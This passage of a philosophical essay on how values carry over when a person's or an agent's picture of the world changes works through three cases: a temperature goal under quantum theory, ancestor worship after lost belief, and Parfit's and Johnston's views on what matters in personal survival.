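Naturalness may also be the wrong thing for a translator to care about. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, borrows an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word refers to a more natural property because the food its members like happens to contain a particular chemical element. That is no reason to think its members have better taste. Likewise, the most natural successor to a person's value may have little to do with what she cared about.

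### What everyone could be talking about

In *A Common Subject for Ethics*, Schroeder (2019) contends that the debate about Moral Twin Earth has obscured an older question. Horgan and Timmons ask how "wrong" could come to refer to a given property, while the older question is which property it could refer to if everyone who argues about what is wrong is arguing about the same one.

Suppose that being wrong is failing to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. This would explain how Jeremy Bentham could know which acts were wrong, since he worked it out by considering their consequences. It is harder to explain how Judith Jarvis Thomson, a philosopher known for her work on abortion and self-defense, could know this, because she usually ignored consequences. Her method would be a terrible guide to the balance of pleasure and pain, yet she knew a good deal about right and wrong,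 including that it is generally wrong to kill innocent people. The difficulty isn't that she would have false beliefs about what wrongness is, since people who thought water was an element were still good at recognizing it.

Someone who believes that wrongness is about pleasure can try to explain Thomson's knowledge in two ways. She may have learned general truths from her elders, although they can't have told her about the new cases she considered. Or she may have used several methods at once, one of which, sympathy with other people's pleasures and pains, was reliable. Schroeder thinks the second explanation deserves attention, but it depends on a psychological claim, and each account of wrongness needs a different one. So some accounts will make better sense than others of what people have been doing when they think about morality.

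Schroeder's main example of a good candidate is the ideal observer theory, on which an act is wrong if the best-informed, most rational and most impartial observer would disapprove of it. Utilitarians, Kantians and Thomson could all have been trying to judge as such an observer would, even if none of them had heard of the theory. Small mistakes about what the observer would think could then explain large disagreements about what is wrong. He allows that there may be no common subject, as relativists believe.

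Schroeder doubts that Horgan and Timmons can refute every account of how moral words refer. They claim to know how to construct a counterexample to any such account. To know that, they must know what our intuitions about meaning respond to, which is a word's role in motivating people. But then a realist can include that role in her account. Schroeder compares them to someone who uses examples about holes to argue that there can be no naturalistic theory of donuts, and then forbids his opponents to mention holes.

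### Deciding which word to follow

In *Good as Usual* (2025), Williamson returned to ethics to defend a realism in which moral properties are so plentiful that nearly any moral word corresponds to one. He discusses an argument by Sharon Street that resembles Moral Twin Earth. She argues that if another community's "good" refers to a different property, no standard independent of both communities' attitudes can determine whose sense of the word is better. Williamson replies that both communities may still be stating mind-independent truths, and that they can disagree about which of their distinctions is more natural.

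Clarke-Doane accepts nearly all of this but thinks it misses the important question, which is about what to do rather than about truth or reference. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, and that by the standards of another community's word, "ought*", we ought* not to. A visitor who knows both facts isn't mistaken about anything, but she still has to decide whether to kill the person. Even an expert who knew exactly what every word refers to couldn't settle this for her. Nor does it help to say that we ought to do what we ought to do, since it is equally true that we ought* to do what we ought* to do.

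A realist might object that no further question remains, because someone who knows what she ought to do has already settled what to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If "settled" describes a fact, there is a parallel fact about what settles* the matter, and the visitor still has to choose. If it expresses a commitment, then the commitment, not the knowledge, ends her deliberation. He concludes that only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, because they regard a judgement about what one ought to do as a kind of decision.

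This argument may prove too much. We could also invent a rival to any standard of good reasoning, and nobody concludes that evidence leaves open what to believe. Clarke-Doane accepts that his argument extends to what we ought to believe, and a reader who finds that absurd has some reason to reject the argument. But a person in the middle of an ontology shift is in a position much closer to the visitor's than most of us are. She may know what her old word "right" referred to and what her new one refers to, and still have to choose which to follow. The people in Yudkowsky's example who valued warmth faced the same choice once they knew what heat was.

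### Evidence beyond the moral role

The woman who thought lying was wrong because God forbids it might look only for something that can tell her what to do and whom to blame. In that case, the law, her neighbors' customs and a new religious leader would all fit. Schroeder's ideal observer is a closer match, because she thought God knew everything, reasoned perfectly and had no favorites.

She can check this candidate against how she used to find out what was right. If she prayed over a quarrel by trying to see it as someone who loved both sides would, she was already doing roughly what the ideal observer theory recommends, and the theory explains why she was often right. If she looked up the answer in scripture and never asked whether it was fair, impartial approval would be a new value for her.

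Her reactions to surprising cases are evidence too. In Genesis, Abraham prepares to kill his son because God told him to. If she was certain that he did right, obedience mattered to her in a way that an ideal observer's approval can't replace. Or suppose a scholar had shown her that the commandment about lying protected only fellow believers. If she would then have felt free to lie to strangers, she is like the person who calls whatever glitters "gold". If she would have kept telling them the truth, she cared about something besides the command. These reactions count most if she recorded them before she lost her faith, in words she still understands, such as "stranger", "promise" and "son".

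Even a good match leaves her to decide whether to be guided by it, but she may not always need to settle this before she acts. Clarke-Doane notes that to decide whether to help a drowning child, a person needs to know that he is drowning, that she can reach him and that he will die without her help, but not that helping him would be good.

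## Three values carried across: temperature, ancestors and personal survival

De Blanc begins his paper with an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent takes temperature to depend on how the atoms there move. It then adopts quantum theory, where atoms aren't fundamental and the model may not mention them at all. De Blanc asks how the agent can still define its goal, but he moves on to the corridor example without working this one through. Temperature is an easy first test of the five steps because physicists have already done most of the matching.

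### Two meanings of temperature

In classical physics, temperature takes part in two relations. The first is between bodies, where A is hotter than B if energy flows from A to B when they touch. The second is between a body and its atoms, whose average kinetic energy is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant.

"Hotter than" survives in quantum theory, since energy still flows one way between bodies in contact. Physicists define thermodynamic temperature by the way a body's entropy S changes as it gains energy E:

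1/T = dS/dE

Entropy is k times the logarithm of the number of microscopic states open to the body. Energy flows to whichever body gains more entropy from it than the other loses, and temperature is defined by 1/T = dS/dE. For a gas of N separate atoms in a fixed volume, the number of states grows as E to the power 3N/2, so S is (3/2)Nk ln E plus a constant. Differentiating gives 1/T = 3Nk/2E, and so E/N = (3/2)kT, the classical relation. In a tank of helium at room temperature, quantum corrections to this are well under a tenth of a per cent, so an agent in charge of the tank would do the same thing whether "temperature" in its goal was defined by the classical relation or by entropy.

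In solids, average kinetic energy is not proportional to temperature. In quantum theory, an atom held in place by its neighbors never stops vibrating, however cold the solid is. If it vibrates at a single frequency, and the smallest step in its energy is k × θ, its average kinetic energy at temperature T equals the classical value for a temperature of (θ/2) coth(θ/(2T)). The table gives this "kinetic temperature" for θ = 100 K, about right for a soft, heavy metal, and θ = 1,300 K, about right for diamond.

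| Thermodynamic temperature | Kinetic temperature, soft metal | Kinetic temperature, diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 303 K | 667 K |
| 30 K | 54 K | 650 K |
| 3 K | 50 K | 650 K |

If the builders had asked for a block of the metal at 10 K, an agent that went by kinetic energy could cool it forever without reaching its target. In diamond, kinetic energy is a poor guide to temperature even at room temperature. When a diamond at 300 K touches the metal at 320 K, energy flows from the metal to the diamond, though the diamond's atoms have more than twice the kinetic energy of the metal's atoms.

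Spins are stranger still. Suppose each of many atomic nuclei in a magnetic field can point with the field or, at an energy cost of ε, against it. If a fraction f point against it, the definition gives:

T = ε / (k ln((1 − f)/f))

With 10 per cent of the nuclei against the field, T is 0.455 ε/k. With 90 per cent, it is −0.455 ε/k. This negative temperature is hotter than any positive one. The nuclei gain entropy by giving energy away, and an ordinary body gains entropy by receiving it, so energy flows from the nuclei to the body. Physicists first produced a negative temperature in 1951, in a crystal of lithium fluoride. An agent that wanted its region as hot as possible would value such nuclei above everything else if it went by "hotter than", and below everything else if it went by the number T. If it went by kinetic energy, it would ignore them, because their energy depends on which way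 they point, not on movement.

So at least two relations could be the old goal, and its wording doesn't settle which. A thermometer exchanges energy with whatever it touches until the flow stops, so it measures thermodynamic temperature, and builders who would have checked the agent's work with one probably meant that. But someone who cools a crystal to get a sharper X-ray picture wants its atoms to move less, so the kinetic reading is faithful to her goal. Either way, the agent can no longer use a single quantity for both purposes.

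Yudkowsky anticipates cases like this in his Arbital article on rescuing the utility function. He imagines that the people in his example, who valued warmth, had counted the heat of both fireplaces and chili peppers as warmth. After learning that the two are different, they might value both or change their minds about one. He calls this a complex rescue and gives no rule for it.

### Ancestors who are not there

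A man believes that the spirits of his ancestors watch over his family, but later stops believing in spirits. While he believed in them, he justified nearly everything he did by whether it made them happy. He looked after the orchard his great-grandfather planted, dealt honestly with customers, supported an idle cousin, wouldn't let his daughter marry outside the clan, and put out a bowl of rice for the dead every evening.

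He could respond in at least four ways. He could give up every value he had justified by the ancestors, which would leave him with very little. He could go on valuing the orchard, honesty and the rest, but drop the ancestors from his explanation. He could keep the explanation but understand it more abstractly, so that "making the ancestors happy" means doing what they would have been glad to see. Or he could keep most of his values and revise those the belief had distorted, such as the rule about his daughter's marriage.

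If he gives everything up, he keeps none of the relations. If he drops only the explanation, as a constructive deonticist would advise, he keeps the verdicts but has no way to extend them. Suppose the cousin needs an expensive operation, and the family could pay for it only by selling the orchard. The man used to think his duties to help the cousin and to keep the orchard came from the same source, which could also have settled which came first. Only the abstract reading keeps the whole pattern, in which acts are right because of how they stand to the ancestors. Selective revision keeps part of it, but the rule about marriage followed from the ancestors' wishes just as honesty did, so he needs a standard from outside the pattern to call only one of them a distortion.

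The abstract reading is ambiguous. The great-grandfather left a letter saying that nobody should ever sell the orchard, but he might think differently if he knew about the cousin's illness. While the man believed in spirits, he didn't need to separate what the great-grandfather wanted in life from what he would want now, because he thought the spirit had seen everything since and could change its mind. The man's own past might help him choose between the two. If the family once cut down diseased trees against the letter's instructions, and he felt sure that the ancestors approved, he was already following what they would want now.

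Even the best match loses something. If he wanted his ancestors to be happy in the way he wants his daughter to be happy, knowing that they would have been glad won't comfort him, because no one is there to be glad or to receive the bowl of rice.

In the discussion of *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, one commenter suggests that a believer who has lost her faith could make a similar replacement and do what God would want if God existed. The commenter thinks this is no more incoherent than taking any other fictional character as a role model. The same commenter raises the harder case of a believer who ranks God's displeasure above every other consideration, so that ordinary goods only break ties. If she stops believing in God, the tie-breakers are all she has left. A respondent doubts that anyone ranks things this way, since religious people often break what they take to be God's commands. The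 respondent adds that someone who did would have to keep acting as if God existed, because a careful reasoner never gives God's existence a probability of zero.

The reply is right if the man gives the ancestors' happiness absolute priority, but not if he gives it a finite weight. Suppose he counts their happiness as 1,000 times as important as his own comfort, then comes to think there is one chance in 10,000 that they exist. Their happiness now counts for a tenth as much as his comfort. His old value would therefore affect his choices less as his belief weakened, and he might never face a crisis.

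### Rescue and its limits

Yudkowsky gives the same advice about God as about caloric. If someone thinks that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God, her theory rested on a factual mistake. He would have her go back to the feelings she had before she adopted the theory, not look for the closest thing to God. On this advice, the man with the orchard should ask what he felt before anyone told him about spirits, perhaps gratitude or grief for his grandmother.

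Yudkowsky takes a different view of theories that did not rest on a mistake. He imagines Alice, who believes in private property partly because of true facts about how East and West Germany fared. When she realizes that her possessions, and even her body, are made of atoms that come and go, she can move the whole theory over to atoms "with all the internal links intact". This is very close to the structural proposal. For Yudkowsky, whether the relations in a moral theory are worth keeping depends on how the person came to hold that theory.

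He also gives the best argument against always going back. Babies don't believe that all thinking beings should have rights. People may have come to believe it partly through mistakes, such as the belief that God created all souls equal, and Christian theology did help cause opposition to slavery. If we discarded everything we had reached through error, we might lose the values we are proudest of. But he also thinks that most explicit moral theories held today are incoherent, evil or both, so preserving them all would be no better. He leaves the question open and suggests that the answer may depend on which method gives results we can bear. He objects to this test too, because the ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future that cares so little for a glorious death in battle.

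Another of his tests is to ask what we would have valued if we had always known the truth. A boy raised in the same family without the belief in spirits might well love the orchard, but he would be very unlikely to put out rice every evening. The test helps us find a comfortable way to live with the facts, but it is weaker as a test of fidelity because it shows what values a different upbringing would have produced, while the man wants to know what to do with the values he has.

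Wei Dai is less hopeful about rescue. The man with the orchard has lost the source of nearly all his values, but his daughter, cousin and customers are still in his ontology, so he has plenty to fall back on. If a change removed people as well, Dai says in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, we should consider that the crisis may have no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled way to translate their values. But evolution put our everyday world models together haphazardly, and there may be no such translation, in which case Dai says despair would be legitimate.

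A commenter objects that the problem has too many solutions, since a coin-collecting robot could interpret its goal in countless ways that still lead it to collect coins in its old surroundings. But there can be many solutions and still no acceptable one. If a hundred translations fit equally well and nothing favors any of them, someone who rejects arbitrary choices will reject them all. She could relax this demand, as an agent's builder might if she only wanted the coins.

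The self is one of the things that might disappear. Dai points out that a person can be selfish just by treating the object labeled "SELF" in her world model differently from the others. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of which particles it was before it could be selfish.

### Parfit's Relation R

Most people assume that there must be a yes-or-no answer to whether they will exist tomorrow. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this could be guaranteed only if each of us were an entity separate from our brain, body and experiences, such as the purely mental Ego Descartes believed in. Parfit thinks the evidence is against such entities, though they might have existed. He compares them to Newton's absolute space. Newton thought an event had its position by its relation to space itself, while we now think it has its position by its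 relations to other events. Similarly, Parfit says, an experience belongs to a particular life because of its relations to other mental and physical events, and there doesn't have to be an Ego that has it.

Parfit calls the most important of these relations Relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from the age of five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being twenty, and so on back. He claims that Relation R is what matters in survival, whatever causes it, and that being the same person matters little in itself.

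Parfit's formula for personal identity is PI = R + U, where U is the fact that R holds between one present person and only one future person. In ordinary life each of us is R-related to exactly one future person, so we can't tell identity and R apart. To separate them, Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets, and that his body and his brothers' brains are fatally injured.

1. If surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body, he would survive.
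2. People have survived with only half a working brain, so he would also survive if surgeons moved one half and the other half were destroyed.
3. Suppose that each half could do everything the whole did, and surgeons moved one half into each brother's body. Two people would wake up, each with Parfit's character and apparent memories.
4. Parfit can't be both of them, because they are two different people. Nor can he be just one, because nothing favors either.
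5. But his relation to each of them is the same as his relation to the survivor in step 2, which contained everything that matters.
6. So everything that matters is present, although neither of them is Parfit.

Parfit admits that surgeons will probably never be able to divide the lower brain, but he thinks imaginary cases can still show us what we believe. Some philosophers resist step 4 by saying that the two people are a single person with a divided mind. Parfit replies that the two might forget each other, meet years later and play tennis, and we would have to say that one person was playing against himself.

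This is a clear case of concern moving from an object to relations, but the match isn't an isomorphism, because identity is one-to-one and R can hold between one person and two. Parfit (1993) discusses an argument based on this logical difference, along with Anthony Brueckner's objection that the argument must show, not assume, that R is what matters.

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines a community in which all children are twins. A child whose twin dies suffers psychological damage, so parents think it very important for a child to have a twin. When some triplets are born, their parents would be foolish to grieve that these children have no twins, since what mattered was having at least one sibling. We know that having a twin mattered because it prevented the damage, which makes the analogy with personal identity persuasive. But we have no equally clear account of why it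 matters to be the same person tomorrow, so Brueckner's objection still has force.

Rival relations, such as the continued existence of the same brain, fit ordinary life as well as R does. If a machine destroyed a traveler and built an exact copy of her on Mars, the copy would be R-related to her but would have a different brain. Otsuka (2016) thinks it can be rational to look forward to the experiences of the people one divides into but not to those of a copy, because someone who divides becomes somebody else, whereas a copy merely replaces her. Everyone so far has had both kinds of continuity, so we can't tell from a person's past choices which one she cared about.

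Parfit relies on our reactions to imaginary cases to settle this. In an interview with The ORB, the philosopher Mark Johnston doubts that these reactions are good evidence. He thinks our concept of a person works by rough generalizations that are good enough for ordinary cases, so a strong intuition about the copy on Mars may not reveal what personal identity requires.

Whichever of these matches we choose, some things are lost. The question "Will that be me?" no longer always has an answer, and Parfit compares it to asking whether a club that stopped meeting and started again years later is the same club. Division would also bring practical losses. If he most wanted to write a certain book, it would be pointless for both of his successors to write it. He also thinks that one kind of concern doesn't carry over. He can care about his child's future pain but can't fearfully anticipate it as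 he does his own, and he suspects that this special dread may have no basis once we stop believing in a separate self. So only part of what people felt about their own survival carries over to Relation R.

### Whether the concern has to move

Johnston denies that giving up the Ego requires us to care about anything new. His target is an argument that Parfit states as follows.

1. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts.
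2. If one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter.
3. So personal identity isn't what matters.

Johnston calls this arguing from below, and proposes to argue from above. He starts from the claim that being the same person matters, and holds that the lower-level facts matter because they make someone the same person. *Johnston versus Johnston* (Kowalczyk 2022) quotes his remark that having R depend on the brain, "although not significant in itself, is of great derivative significance". On this view, the self is like warmth in Yudkowsky's example, something we kept caring about after learning what it consists of.

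Kowalczyk supports Johnston with an example about pain. Suppose that pain turned out to be the firing of nerve fibers called C-fibers, and that other fibers differed from them only in having a fatty coating. After this discovery we would think that the coating mattered, even though it seems trivial. Johnston also objects that Parfit's method would imply that nothing matters if everything consists of facts about particles and no such fact matters in itself.

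Parfit replies that he means a closer connection than the one between people and particles. Someone who knew how every particle in a body moved, and understood our concepts, still couldn't work out all the important facts about the person. But someone who knew all about the physical and psychological continuities would have nothing left to learn except which words to use. He considers a patient whose heart is beating but who will never be conscious again. If the heartbeat doesn't matter in itself, Parfit thinks, it can't start to matter just because it makes the word "alive" correct.

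This answers the charge of nihilism and weakens the example about nerve fibers. Whether a creature is in pain is a real question even for someone who knows about the coatings on its nerve fibers, whereas in Parfit's view there is no such further question about identity. But his reply doesn't refute Johnston's main suggestion. A person can care about a whole made of parts without treating it as something extra, as someone might love a small wood without thinking it is anything besides its trees.

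According to *Johnston on fission* (2004), which disputes Johnston's reasoning, he also holds that it is indeterminate who survives when a person divides, and that such cases have no implications for what matters in the actual world. In *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, Bělohrad (2014) describes Johnston's wider view that our concern for ourselves is justified even without a theory of what we are, at least until something defeats it. Bělohrad thinks this justification needs such a theory.

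Parfit thinks the choice between his view and Johnston's matters even for someone who will never divide, because connectedness, unlike identity, comes in degrees. A woman of twenty-five will be the same person at eighty, but she will have few of her present memories and intentions. If identity is what matters, she should care as much about the pains of her eighties as about next year's, but if connectedness matters too, she may have some reason to care less about the later ones.
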